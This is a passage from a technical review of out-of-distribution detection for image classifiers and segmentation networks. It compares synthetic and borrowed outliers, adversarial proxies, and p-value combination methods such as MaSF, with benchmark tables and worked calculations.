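Other methods generate outliers and retrain the network to recognise them. Retraining changes the activations used to compute the scores and can also change the classifier's accuracy, whereas weighting the scores leaves the classifier's predictions unchanged.

An early example is another 2018 paper by the four researchers who proposed the Mahalanobis detector. They trained a classifier together with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator turns random numbers into images and a discriminator learns to distinguish these from training images. The generator's loss falls when the discriminator classifies its images as real. The researchers added a term to this loss that falls when the classifier spreads its probability for the generated images evenly over the classes. Together, the two terms push the generator towards images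 that resemble the training data but do not clearly belong to any class, so they lie near the boundaries between classes. Meanwhile, the classifier learns to give these images a low top probability.

Later comparisons did not favour this method. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) reports large gains from fine-tuning networks already trained with a GAN on a large and varied set of real images. In *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis*, Karzanov and Detyniecki (2026) list results for an object-detection network on two sets of test outliers. Training with GAN images gave AUROCs of 83.7% and 82.7%, about the same as the 83.7% and 83.0% from an energy score that uses no training outliers.

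### Outliers sampled in feature space

Generating a convincing image is difficult, but the last layer of a classifier receives only a short vector of features. Virtual outlier synthesis (VOS), a method from 2022, samples outliers directly as feature vectors. It repeats these steps during training:

1. Keep the recent feature vectors of each class, and fit a Gaussian distribution to them.
2. Draw random vectors from each Gaussian, and keep only the least likely ones as outliers.
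3. Pass the training features and the outliers through the last layer, and compute an energy for each from its logits $f_k$.
4. Adjust the network so that the energy separates the two groups.

The energy is

$$E = -\log\sum_k \exp(f_k)$$

Inputs that produce no large logit have a higher energy. With three classes, for example, the logits 5, 0 and 0 give an energy of −5.0, while the logits 1, 1 and 1 give −2.1. The last step uses a logistic regression loss on a small learned function of the energy. Unlike in score weighting, minimising this loss also changes the network that produces the energy.

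VOS outliers lie close to the training data. Suppose the features have 128 dimensions and follow a Gaussian. A typical feature vector then has a Mahalanobis distance of about 11.3 from its class mean, and the least likely of 10,000 vectors drawn from that Gaussian has a distance of about 14. The extra distance is usually spread over all directions, so the outlier deviates by about 1.24 standard deviations in each, compared with 1 for a typical vector.

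If the features of a class aren't Gaussian, the sampled vectors can land in the wrong places, including among the features of real training images. Non-parametric outlier synthesis (NPOS), the successor to VOS, avoids the Gaussian model. It selects training features whose nearest neighbours are relatively far away, adds random noise to those features, and keeps the new points that lie farthest from the training features.

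### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Both VOS and NPOS concentrate on the edges of the classes. Li and Zhang (2025), in *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, aim for a wider range of outliers. Their method, HamOS, projects the features onto a sphere and starts halfway between the centres of two neighbouring classes. For any point $z$, it estimates how atypical the point is as

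$$P(z) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(r_u(z) + r_v(z)\big)$$

where $r_u(z)$ and $r_v(z)$ are the distances from $z$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour in each of the two classes. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo treats $-\log P(z)$ as a landscape and gives the point a random push. The point then moves through many small steps under the influence of the slope, which tends to carry it towards more atypical places. HamOS rejects a new position if it is too likely under the density of any training class. It keeps the positions from successive rounds, so the outliers range from hard to easy.

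Li and Zhang fine-tuned pretrained networks for 20 passes through the training data. The table gives the networks' mean AUROC over five outlier sets for CIFAR and four for ImageNet. CIDER, a training method that uses no outliers, packs each class tightly together and moves the classes apart.

| Method | Outliers used in training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score, no fine-tuning | None | 91.8% | 78.3% | – |
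| CIDER | None | 95.8% | 81.8% | 84.9% |
| VOS | Gaussian samples | 91.4% | 81.4% | 87.9% |
| NPOS | Noise around edge features | 96.6% | 81.0% | 83.5% |
| HamOS | Monte Carlo samples | 97.1% | 83.6% | 88.6% |

HamOS did best on all three, but much of its advantage over the plain energy score comes from the training method. HamOS includes CIDER's loss, and CIDER alone accounts for four of the five points gained on CIFAR-10. The outliers also seem to help, because HamOS improved detection with every similar loss Li and Zhang tried. Accuracy fell slightly, from 95.2% to 94.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 76.7% to 76.1% on CIFAR-100.

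Whether VOS or NPOS does better depends on the test. NPOS was five points ahead on CIFAR-10 and four behind on ImageNet. *Going Beyond Conventional OOD Detection* (Regmi, 2024) reports larger differences. In one of its tests, the network classified birds that usually appeared against a matching background, and the outliers had similar backgrounds but different content. NPOS reached an AUROC of 89.0%, compared with 77.2% for the softmax score. In another, the network was trained on car models and the outliers were closely related. There NPOS reached only 56.0%, while the softmax score reached 87.1% and VOS 86.4%.

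### Outliers along directions of low variance

Karzanov and Detyniecki use the shape of each class to decide where to put outliers. They find the directions that explain most of the variance in its features, typically 90%, and choose a direction $v$ from those that remain. An outlier then has the form

$$z = \mu + \alpha v$$

where $\mu$ is the class mean. To choose $\alpha$, they compute the Mahalanobis scores of held-out training images. A search finds the two values of $\alpha$ at which the outlier's distance matches the 95th and 99th percentiles of these images, and the method draws $\alpha$ at random between them.

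These outliers differ greatly from VOS outliers, even at a similar overall distance. For Gaussian features with 128 dimensions, the two percentiles correspond to squared distances of about 155 and 168. Because each outlier deviates in only one direction, it has to lie 12.5 to 13 standard deviations from the mean in that direction. Using such outliers makes sense if real outliers depart from the training data mainly in low-variance directions, as Kamoi and Kobayashi found for house numbers.

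Karzanov and Detyniecki tested the method, GCOS, on four problems where the outliers come from the same field as the training data: digits in unfamiliar colours, unfamiliar dog breeds, defective industrial parts, and retinal images showing other diseases. The table gives the AUROC. Dream-OOD and NCIS generate outliers with a diffusion model.

| Method | Digits | Dogs | Parts | Retina | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
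| Energy score, no outliers | 85.6% | 88.4% | 94.9% | 69.7% | 84.6% |
| VOS | 94.7% | 99.3% | 80.4% | 70.5% | 86.2% |
| Dream-OOD | 96.0% | 79.0% | 94.7% | 73.4% | 85.8% |
| NCIS | 96.7% | 99.4% | 96.5% | 75.3% | 92.0% |
| GCOS, main result | 99.5% | 99.6% | 95.6% | 79.2% | 93.5% |
| GCOS, mean of five runs | 92.9% | 97.4% | 98.7% | 76.6% | 91.4% |

The main result ranks GCOS first, but the mean for GCOS over five runs is slightly below the figure for NCIS. Some other baselines are also doubtful. The softmax score reached only 56.2% for dogs, compared with 88.4% for the energy score without outliers. Both scores are computed from the logits and usually give much closer results, so they may have come from different networks or settings.

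Synthetic outliers can also make detection worse. Compared with using no outliers, VOS lowered the AUROC by 14 points for industrial parts, and Dream-OOD lowered it by 9 points for dogs. GCOS did worse than Gaussian samples on the standard near outliers. With CIFAR-10 as the training data and CIFAR-100 as the outliers, the AUROC was 82.5% with GCOS and 87.1% with Gaussian samples. With the datasets swapped, the figures were 72.5% and 76.5%. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, GCOS and VOS were almost equal, at 94.3% and 94.1%.

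### Outliers from diffusion models

A diffusion model generates an image by removing noise in many small steps, often guided by a text prompt. Dream-OOD links the features of training images to the text representations of their class names. It then samples points in regions of low likelihood, and the diffusion model turns them into photorealistic images. NCIS replaces Dream-OOD's simple sampling step with a learned transformation that can follow curved class shapes.

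The position of the sampled point matters a lot. *Dream the Impossible* (2023), the Dream-OOD paper, shows that adding random noise directly to the text representation tends to produce either ordinary images of the class or images barely related to it, and neither kind helps much in learning where the class ends.

The same paper compares generated and real images as proxy outliers for CIFAR-100, with the same training set-up. With 100,000 generated images, the network detected 59.7% of outliers at a 5% false-alarm rate, compared with 45.7% for 300,000 real images. Its AUROC was slightly lower, at 90.2% compared with 91.3%. Generated images can therefore do about as well as a large collection of real ones, though which is better depends on the measure.

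Diffusion models reduce the need to collect outliers but still depend on outside data, because they were trained on huge image collections. Regmi notes that this limits their use in highly novel fields that the models do not cover. Generating images also takes far more computation than sampling feature vectors.

### Borrowing a large collection of images

Outlier exposure, introduced in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, trains the network on real images from another source. It uses the same loss term for outliers as ALOE, but without the adversarial perturbation. With ten classes, the term reaches its minimum of 2.30 when the network gives every class the same probability. If the network gives one class 91% and each of the others 1%, the term is 4.15.

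The outlier images need to be varied. When *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* used noisy images as outliers, the classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting new outliers. *Towards Trustworthy Dataset Distillation* found that random noise or a single outlier dataset helped very little when networks were trained on ten condensed images per class.

Even real photographs can help one network and harm another. Regmi used pictures of cars as training outliers for the bird network and for a network trained on faces. Compared with the plain softmax score, the AUROC rose from 77.2% to 92.6% for the birds but fell from 82.5% to 70.2% for the faces. The test outliers for both networks shared incidental features with the training images, such as the background. Training on car pictures may teach a network to recognise cars and street scenes without teaching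 it which features of a face matter.

Images from the web also often include classes the network should accept. In *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that training on such a mixture makes a network rely on superficial differences between datasets and fail on outliers from elsewhere. They sort the images by energy during training. Images that look clearly familiar join the training classes, those that look clearly unfamiliar serve as outliers, and the rest are ignored.

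Near outliers are hard to cover even with carefully selected proxy outliers. *BootOOD* (2025) notes that a chosen collection may not reflect the fine distinctions between similar classes, and that a classifier can lose accuracy when it must also handle many kinds of outlier. *BootOOD* therefore makes artificial outlier features from the training data.

### Adversarial and other proxies under equal conditions

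Two studies come close to a direct comparison, although both train the network on the proxies. *A Continual Learning Framework for Adaptive Defect Classification and Inspection* (2022) starts with a classifier of handwritten zeros and ones. It trains one detector with PGD images as outliers and another with real eights and nines, then tests both on twos and threes. The detector trained on PGD images fails to identify the new digits, while the other separates them from the zeros and ones.

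The PGD images were much easier to separate from zeros and ones than the new digits were, which may have affected the threshold as well as the training. The method sets its threshold so that the detector flags a chosen share of the training outliers, here 80%. If those outliers have extreme scores, the threshold can be so extreme that milder outliers go undetected. Setting the threshold on in-distribution images, as in the FGSM recipe, would avoid this error. The test also favours real digits, because eights and nines share a handwriting style with twos and threes.

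Regmi compared three ways of altering the pixels that most affect the logit of the correct class. One shuffles these pixels. The other two move them along the gradient $G$ of that logit, restricted to the same pixels:

$$x' = x \pm \alpha G$$

Subtracting lowers the correct class's logit, as an attack on the classifier does. Adding raises it, but a large $\alpha$ still destroys the features that identify the object. In both cases, the network learned to give the altered images equal probabilities for all classes. The table gives the AUROC on outliers that closely resemble the training images.

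| Proxy | Aircraft | Cars |
|---|---|---|
| None (softmax score) | 80.5% | 87.1% |
| Shuffled pixels | 83.9% | 85.4% |
| Gradient subtracted | 83.6% | 86.3% |
| Gradient added | 89.8% | 91.9% |

The attack-like step and the shuffling gave similar results, and for cars both did slightly worse than using no outliers. Adding the gradient was clearly better. Regmi explains this by how much the network can learn from each image. When the correct class's logit falls, the network already tends to be uncertain, so it learns little from the image. When the object is destroyed but the logit is high, the network is making a confident mistake that training can correct. This explanation is incomplete for attacks in general, because lowering the correct class's logit can make the network confident in another class. For example, networks gave the FGSM images of Goodfellow and colleagues wrong labels with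 very high probabilities.

Neither study settles which proxies are best for weighting the scores of a fixed network. An image that is of little use for training a network may still show which channels react to unusual input. Dong and colleagues and Erdil and colleagues both used a fixed ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10. For detecting house numbers, the AUROC was 99.6% with shuffled proxies and 98.5% with FGSM proxies. But the two detectors also differ in their channel scores and in the classifiers that combine them, so the gap cannot be attributed to the proxies. A fair test would train the same detector on each kind of proxy and change nothing else.

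## Can scores be combined without any outliers?

A builder can convert each score into a p-value using in-distribution data alone, then combine the p-values with a fixed rule. The rule has no weights to learn, so the builder needs neither real outliers nor proxies. However, the rule cannot give more weight to the layers where outliers are easiest to detect.

### From scores to p-values

To estimate a score's p-value, a builder computes the score for $n$ in-distribution images and counts the number $k$ whose scores are at least as extreme as the test image's:

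$$q = \frac{k+1}{n+1}$$

If 12 of 999 images have a Mahalanobis score at least as low as the test image's, the test image's p-value is 13/1,000, or 0.013. Both 13 and 1,000 include the test image itself, which keeps the p-value above zero. If the test image is in-distribution and the network didn't train on any of the 1,000 images, the test image is equally likely to have any rank among them. So the chance of a p-value of 0.05 or less is at most 5%, whatever the distribution of the scores.

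Standardised scores lack this property. *Combine and Conquer* (Dadalto, Alberge and colleagues, 2024) points out that standardising corrects a score's mean and variance but not its skewness or multiple peaks. For example, only 0.13% of images lie more than three standard deviations above the mean if a score is Gaussian, but 1.8% do if it follows an exponential distribution. An image exactly three standard deviations above the mean adds the same amount to a sum of standardised scores in both cases, although its p-value is 0.0013 in the first and 0.018 in the second.

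### Fisher's rule and Simes's rule

Fisher's rule adds the logarithms of $m$ p-values:

$$F = -2\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ln q_i$$

If the p-values are independent, $F$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $2m$ degrees of freedom for in-distribution images. With $P$ as the product of all the p-values, the combined p-value is

$$P\sum_{k=0}^{m-1}\frac{(-\ln P)^k}{k!}$$

Simes's rule sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, $q_{(1)} \le q_{(2)} \le \dots \le q_{(m)}$, and takes

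$$\min_i \frac{m}{i}\,q_{(i)}$$

Suppose four layers give p-values of 0.04, 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60. Their product is 0.00072, and its negative natural logarithm is 7.24. Fisher's rule gives a combined p-value of 0.00072 × (1 + 7.24 + 26.2 + 63.2) = 0.070. Simes's rule takes the smallest of 0.04 × 4 = 0.16, 0.10 × 2 = 0.20, 0.30 × 4/3 = 0.40 and 0.60, which is 0.16.

| P-values | Fisher | Simes |
|---|---|---|
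| 0.04, 0.10, 0.30, 0.60 | 0.070 | 0.16 |
| 0.002, 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 | 0.058 | 0.008 |

Fisher's rule gives a lower result than Simes's when several layers are mildly unusual, and a higher one when one layer is extremely unusual and the others are ordinary. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, only Fisher's rule would flag the first image, and at 1%, only Simes's would flag the second.

### When p-values depend on each other

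The Fisher results in the table assume independent p-values, but the layers of a network often respond to the same features. In the extreme case, all four layers always have the same p-value. If that value is 0.07, Fisher's rule gives a combined p-value of 0.0065, even though three of the layers add no information. With a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, the rule would flag 14.4% of in-distribution images.

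Recalibration solves this problem. The builder computes $F$ for held-out in-distribution images and ranks the test image among them. The first image in the table has an $F$ of 14.5. If 95 of 999 held-out images have an $F$ at least that high, its p-value is 0.096 instead of 0.070. The held-out images pass through the same layers, so their values of $F$ reflect the dependence.

Brown's correction needs only the variance $V$ of $F$ over in-distribution images. It approximates $F$ by a chi-squared variable with $f$ degrees of freedom, multiplied by $c$:

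$$c = \frac{V}{4m}, \qquad f = \frac{8m^2}{V}$$

For four independent p-values, $V$ is 16, which leaves Fisher's rule unchanged. If each pair of terms in $F$ has a correlation of 0.5, $V$ rises to 40, and the first image's p-value becomes 0.14. For four identical layers, the correction gives exactly the p-value of one layer. Brown's correction can work with fewer held-out images than recalibration because it estimates a single variance, but its p-values are approximate.

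Both methods correct the false-alarm rate, but neither removes the extra variation in $F$, which makes outliers harder to distinguish.

### MaSF step by step

Haroush, Frostig and colleagues (2021), in *A Statistical Framework for Efficient Out of Distribution Detection*, use both rules in a detector called MaSF, short for Max-Simes-Fisher. It leaves the trained network unchanged. If the network labels a test image "dog", the detector works as follows:

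1. Take the maximum of each channel over all image positions, in every convolutional and fully connected layer.
2. Compare each maximum with those of the same channel for training images of dogs. The p-value is twice the share of dog images that lie at least as far out in the same tail. A channel that only 1% of dog images exceed gets a p-value of 0.02.
3. Combine the channels of each layer with Simes's rule.
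4. Combine the layers with Fisher's rule.
5. Rank the resulting $F$ among held-out images of dogs to get the final p-value.

The second step counts both tails because an outlier can make a channel unusually active or unusually quiet. The third step uses Simes's rule to correct for the number of channels. Without this correction, in-distribution images would often look atypical by chance in large layers. For example, CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class. If each of 512 independent channels had a 1 in 500 chance of an extreme value, 64% of in-distribution images would have at least one.

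Haroush and colleagues chose this design from eight variants, using their mean detection rates at 5% false alarms on the 2018 benchmark.

| Rule across channels | Rule across layers | Channel maximum | Channel average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simes | Fisher | 96.4% | 91.1% |
| Fisher | Fisher | 95.3% | 89.8% |
| Simes | Simes | 95.3% | 87.9% |
| Fisher | Simes | 90.1% | 80.1% |

The detector uses no outliers, but Haroush and colleagues chose its best variant using the same outliers as in the final test. The 96.4% figure therefore probably overstates the detector's performance somewhat.

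Fisher's advantage across layers suggests that outliers tend to disturb many layers at once. Simes's advantage across channels could mean that only a few channels react to an outlier, or that many channels repeat the same information. The second explanation fits better with another test, where Haroush and colleagues kept a random tenth of the channels and still detected 95.2% of outliers. If only a few channels reacted, discarding 90% of all channels should have reduced detection more.

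Using many layers was essential. When the detector used only one layer near the end of the network, its best mean detection rate was 64.7%.

### What the false-alarm guarantee covers

If the held-out images are independent of the training data and the network predicts the right class, an in-distribution image is guaranteed to have at most a 5% chance of a final MaSF p-value of 0.05 or less.

Wrong predictions weaken the guarantee. If the network mistakes a dog for a cat, the detector compares the image with cats and may find it atypical. For a threshold $\alpha$ and a network with accuracy $a$, the false-alarm rate is at most

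$$\alpha a + (1-a)$$

With a threshold of 5%, this limit is 9.75% for a network that is 95% accurate and 25.9% for one that is 78% accurate, like the CIFAR-100 networks. These are worst cases, in which the detector flags every misclassified image.

Haroush and colleagues also describe a stricter test that computes a p-value for every class and raises an alarm only if the largest is at most 0.05. Since the correct class is always included, the false-alarm rate stays within 5% even if the network's prediction is wrong. However, the test misses outliers that look typical of any one class.

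The guarantee is also an average over all the held-out sets a builder might have drawn. A particular detector's false-alarm rate varies around 5%, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points for 999 held-out images and 2.2 points for 99.

None of this guarantees that the detector will catch outliers, since even random scores can meet a false-alarm limit. In *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues (2022) note that no theoretical guarantee of detection is possible without prior information about the outliers.

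In the benchmark test, Haroush and colleagues estimated all the distributions from training images, which violates the conditions of the guarantee. They then set the threshold on in-distribution test images, as for the other detectors. When they repeated the test with held-out images for the CIFAR-10 and SVHN networks, the mean detection rate over those 12 combinations was 98.1%, the same as before. They left out CIFAR-100 because it has too few held-out images per class.

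### The Gram-matrix score

The detector in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices* also avoids outliers but doesn't use p-values. It measures how strongly pairs of channels respond at the same image positions. Let $A$ be a matrix of a layer's activations, with one row per channel and one column per position. The Gram matrix of order $r$ is

$$G^{(r)} = \Big(A^{r}\,(A^{r})^{\top}\Big)^{1/r}$$

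where the powers and roots apply to each entry separately. At order 1, each entry multiplies the activations of two channels at every position and adds up the products.

Higher orders emphasise strong activations. If two channels both have activations 1, 1, 1 and 1, their entry is 4 at order 1 and 2 at order 2. If both have activations 2, 0, 0 and 0, the entry is 4 at both orders. The detector uses orders 1 to 10.

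For each class, the builder records the minimum and maximum of every entry over the training images. The deviation of a test image's entry is zero if the entry lies within the range for the image's predicted class. Otherwise, the deviation is the distance to the nearest end of the range, divided by the absolute value of that end. For example, if the range is 2 to 4, a value of 5 gives a deviation of 0.25.

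The detector adds up the deviations within each layer and divides the sum by the layer's average deviation over held-out in-distribution images, which puts the layers on a similar scale without learned weights. It then adds the results for all layers. To save time, the detector compares the sum of each row of the Gram matrix instead of every entry, which changed the results by less than 0.5%.

The range comparison may matter more than the Gram matrix. Haroush and colleagues tested a similar range-based score with order-1 Gram matrices and with channel maxima, using Fisher's rule to combine layers. The mean detection rate was 89.3% with Gram matrices and 91.7% with maxima. However, the original experiments had found higher orders much more informative than order 1, so this test probably understates how much Gram matrices contribute to the full score.

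Gram matrices are also slow to compute. On a small network that takes 12.4 milliseconds to process an image, computing the scores took another 394 milliseconds with Gram matrices, 29 with Mahalanobis distances and 12 with MaSF.

### Comparison with detectors tuned on proxies

The table compares these two detectors with the Mahalanobis detector and the residual flow, both tuned on FGSM proxies. It gives detection rates at a 5% false alarm rate for selected combinations, along with the mean and minimum over all 18.

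| Training data and network | Outliers | Mahalanobis, FGSM | Flow, FGSM | Gram matrices | MaSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | SVHN | 75.8% | 91.0% | 97.6% | 99.0% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | SVHN | 62.2% | 48.9% | 89.3% | 83.7% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | SVHN | 41.9% | 74.1% | 80.8% | 89.7% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | TinyImageNet | 70.3% | 77.5% | 94.8% | 96.1% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | LSUN | 56.6% | 70.4% | 96.6% | 98.2% |
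| SVHN, DenseNet | CIFAR-10 | 97.5% | 90.0% | 80.4% | 86.8% |
| Mean of all 18 | | 86.2% | 89.6% | 94.9% | 96.4% |
| Worst of all 18 | | 41.9% | 48.9% | 80.4% | 83.7% |

The detectors without proxies have higher means and much higher minimums. MaSF's mean is close to the 96.6% that the flow reached when Zisselman and Tamar tuned it on real outliers. The gains are largest for the CIFAR-100 ResNet, where the proxies had worked worst.

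The clearest exception is the DenseNet trained on SVHN and tested with CIFAR-10 images as outliers, where both proxy-tuned detectors beat MaSF and Gram matrices. Haroush and colleagues suggest that MaSF has more difficulty with DenseNets because these networks pass each layer's output to many later layers. Even distant layers are then correlated, which increases the variance of $F$.

We cannot attribute the overall gap to the proxies alone, because the detectors also use different scores. A more direct comparison keeps the Mahalanobis score and changes how the layers are combined. Haroush and colleagues converted each layer's Mahalanobis distance into a p-value and combined the layers with Fisher's rule. This detector had a mean detection rate of 86.7%, compared with about 84% for the proxy-tuned detector in Zisselman and Tamar's repeat of the 2018 test. This gap is much smaller than the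 one between MaSF and the proxy-tuned detectors.

The effect also varied greatly between outlier datasets. For the CIFAR-100 ResNet, the detection rate rose from 38.4% to 90.1% for LSUN but fell from 66.5% to 22.9% for house numbers. Even this comparison does not isolate the effect of the weights, because only the proxy-tuned version used the pixel step. It still suggests that most of MaSF's advantage comes from its channel scores.

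Some of the high rates also depend on the benchmark's shrunken images, which contain traces of image processing. With the CIFAR-100 DenseNet, MaSF detected 97.2% of the shrunken LSUN images but only 47.8% of the cropped ones. Images of house numbers do not have this problem, and MaSF's lead is even larger on them. It detected an average of 92.7% of them across the four CIFAR networks, compared with 67.4% for the proxy-tuned Mahalanobis detector and 75.0% for the proxy-tuned flow.

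### Near outliers

Giving every layer the same influence hurts detection when only late layers respond to an outlier. With a CIFAR-10 ResNet and CIFAR-100 images as outliers, MaSF detected 32.4% of the outliers, while the plain softmax score detected 33.7%. With the datasets swapped, MaSF detected 5.7%, barely more than its false-alarm rate, while softmax detected 17.6%. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices* also reports poor results on such near outliers.

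Haroush and colleagues tried giving the final layer more weight in Fisher's sum. At 10% of the total weight, the CIFAR-10 ResNet detected 37.8% of CIFAR-100 images, and the mean over the 18 benchmark combinations rose slightly, to 96.8%. At 50%, the benchmark mean fell to 72.2%, and the CIFAR-100 ResNet detected no outliers at all. With only 500 training images per class, the final layer's p-values were so coarse that many in-distribution images shared the lowest possible value with the outliers. Someone without outliers could not know which weight to choose.

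### Later methods

Later detectors apply similar rules to other scores. Dadalto and colleagues convert 14 existing detection scores to p-values and combine them using rules from meta-analysis, the branch of statistics that pools the results of separate studies.

Magesh and colleagues combine Mahalanobis and Gram scores from several layers with the energy score, which makes 11 scores for a ResNet. They use a stricter form of Simes's rule that raises an alarm only if the Simes value is at most $\alpha/C$, where

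$$C = (1+\epsilon)\sum_{j=1}^{K}\frac{1}{j}$$

and $K$ is the number of scores. The sum, which is 3.02 for 11 scores, makes the false-alarm limit valid for any kind of dependence between them. The factor $1+\epsilon$ extends the guarantee to the particular held-out set the builder has, with high probability, provided the set is large enough. For $\epsilon = 1$ and a false-alarm limit of 10%, the Simes value of 11 scores has to be below 0.017.

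The combination was much more consistent than single scores. For a CIFAR-10 DenseNet at 10% false alarms, the energy score detected 96.9% of LSUN images but only 42.4% of house numbers, while the combination detected 97.8% and 94.6%. Adding scores can also make detection worse. With the SVHN DenseNet and CIFAR-10 images as outliers, the Mahalanobis scores alone detected 97.6% of the outliers, and all the scores together detected 95.2%.

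*Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Multitesting-based Layer-wise Feature Fusion* (Li, Li et al., 2024) compared five combination rules, and Fisher's had the highest detection rate. With distances to the nearest training images in a ResNet-18, Fisher's rule raised the mean detection rate from 75.9% with the last layer alone to 92.5% for CIFAR-10, and from 32.2% to 65.2% for CIFAR-100. Part of the gain may come from extra false alarms, because the threshold for Fisher's rule assumes that the layers are independent. The AUROC for CIFAR-10, which does not depend on a threshold, rose only from 95.8% to 96.9%. With the energy score and a different network, the detection rate rose by just three percentage points.

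Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Layer Adaptive Deep Neural Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection*, train a one-class support vector machine at each layer and use the most atypical score. They tune the method on artificial outliers made from the training data, so it needs no real outliers but still relies on proxies. For a CIFAR-10 ResNet, it detected 80.3% of outliers on average, compared with 54.5% for softmax.

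*Prototype Fusion* (2026) uses an even simpler rule. At each of the network's last three stages, it computes the cosine similarity between the vector of channel averages and each class's mean vector. The similarity is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction. The detector takes the highest similarity at each stage and averages the three with equal weights. If an image's highest similarities are 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80, its confidence value is 0.85. In-distribution images tend to have values close to 1.

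The table gives detection rates at 5% false alarms with a ResNet-18.

| Training data | Outliers | Softmax | Prototype Fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 80.8% | 94.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 53.7% | 49.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 17.0% | 77.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 22.7% | 20.2% |

The method does much better than softmax on house numbers but slightly worse on near outliers, the same pattern as with MaSF. Unlike a p-value, the average similarity has no built-in false-alarm rate.

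### Why no rule is best against every outlier

When the distribution of outliers is known, the best possible test at a given false-alarm rate compares how probable the observed scores are for outliers and for in-distribution images. Different outliers lead to different best tests, so no single test can be the best for all of them.

Magesh and colleagues illustrate this with two independent scores that follow a standard Gaussian for in-distribution images, with high values counting as atypical. If outliers raise both scores by 1, the best test uses the sum of the scores. If they raise one score by 1 and lower the other by 1, the sum has the same distribution as for in-distribution images, and the best test uses the difference. The table gives the detection rates at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The one-sided version of Simes's rule counts only high scores as atypical, while the two-sided version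 also counts low ones.

| Rule | Both scores rise | First rises, second falls | Both scores fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 41% | 5% | 0.1% |
| First minus second | 5% | 41% | 5% |
| Simes, one-sided | 32% | 17% | 0.3% |
| Simes, two-sided | 21% | 21% | 21% |

The two-sided version of Simes's rule is never the best here, but it is the only method that detects more than 5% of each of the three kinds of outlier. Weights learned from proxies have the same weakness as the sum and the difference.

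Haroush and colleagues conclude that a practical approach is to maintain a set of specialised detectors and add new ones as new kinds of outlier appear. Because each detector produces a p-value, the builder can add another without retraining the rest. But with each addition, a detector needs a lower p-value to flag an image on its own. At a 5% false-alarm rate, Simes's rule requires that p-value to be at most 0.025 with two detectors and 0.005 with ten.

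## Does the method carry over to other tasks and models?

Weighting detection scores with adversarial proxies can work for any network with a differentiable loss, as long as the scores do not depend on class labels. It has been less useful for text, where a small gradient step does not produce another sentence.

### What has to change

The Mahalanobis score measures the distance to the nearest class mean, which makes sense only if each input belongs to one class. A segmentation network labels every pixel, and a brain scan contains grey matter, white matter and fluid, so the scan as a whole has no single class. MaSF and the Gram-matrix detector have the same problem, because they compare an image with training images of its predicted class.

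Erdil and colleagues argue that, without class labels, fitting a single Gaussian per layer to all training images may be too restrictive. Their method uses channel densities, which require neither class labels nor a single Gaussian fit.

FGSM does need a label, but any kind will do. A common loss for segmentation averages over the $P$ pixels of an image:

$$L(x,y) = -\frac{1}{P}\sum_{j=1}^{P}\log p_j(y_j)$$

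Here $y_j$ is the correct tissue at pixel $j$, and $p_j(y_j)$ is the probability the network assigns to it. The gradient of this loss shows how to change each pixel value so that the segmentation as a whole gets worse. The rest of the method stays the same.

### Brain scans

Erdil and colleagues trained two U-Nets, a standard architecture for medical segmentation, to assign 15 labels to brain scans. They trained one on T1-weighted scans of 11 patients from Caltech and the other on T1-weighted scans of 21 patients from the Human Connectome Project (HCP). The outliers were T1-weighted scans from other sources and T2-weighted scans from HCP, in which fluid looks bright instead of dark. In one example, a network trained on T1-weighted scans segments a patient's T1-weighted scan well but the same patient's T2-weighted scan poorly.

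They compared their detector with five others:

- **Softmax:** the average softmax probability of the foreground classes.
- **Pixel density:** a 1994 method that applies kernel density estimation directly to the pixels.
- **Rotation:** the top probability of a separate network that predicts how far an image has been turned.
- **RaPP:** an autoencoder, which compresses and reconstructs each image. The score compares its internal features for the image and for the reconstruction.
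- **Joint:** one network trained on both rotation and reconstruction.

The table gives the AUROC.

| Training scans | Outliers | Softmax | Pixel density | Rotation | RaPP | Joint | Channel densities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech | Stanford, T1 | 48.3% | 81.7% | 63.5% | 52.4% | 54.3% | 89.3% |
| Caltech | HCP, T1 | 39.3% | 75.8% | 55.1% | 40.1% | 45.4% | 94.0% |
| Caltech | HCP, T2 | 42.2% | 92.9% | 43.8% | 52.8% | 47.9% | 94.6% |
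| HCP | Stanford, T1 | 71.3% | 39.0% | 84.4% | 67.1% | 83.8% | 90.4% |
| HCP | Caltech, T1 | 68.4% | 17.2% | 87.2% | 59.4% | 79.6% | 96.8% |
| HCP | HCP, T2 | 72.9% | 62.1% | 57.8% | 70.6% | 73.4% | 95.6% |

Channel densities did best in every row. The separate networks did poorly because they worked too well on unfamiliar scans. The rotation network trained on HCP scans predicted about 75% of angles correctly for both in-distribution scans and outliers, and the autoencoder reconstructed scans from all sources equally well.

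The detection rates with false alarms held at 5% are less impressive. Channel densities caught 88.3% of the Caltech scans and 81.2% of the T2-weighted scans with the HCP network, but only 55% to 60% of the outliers in the other four tests. These figures are correct only if Erdil and colleagues calculated the rates as they describe, which is doubtful for their CIFAR tests. For Stanford scans with the HCP network, the joint method caught 54.9%, compared with 55.2% for channel densities. The joint method is slightly ahead in an appendix table of average error rates.

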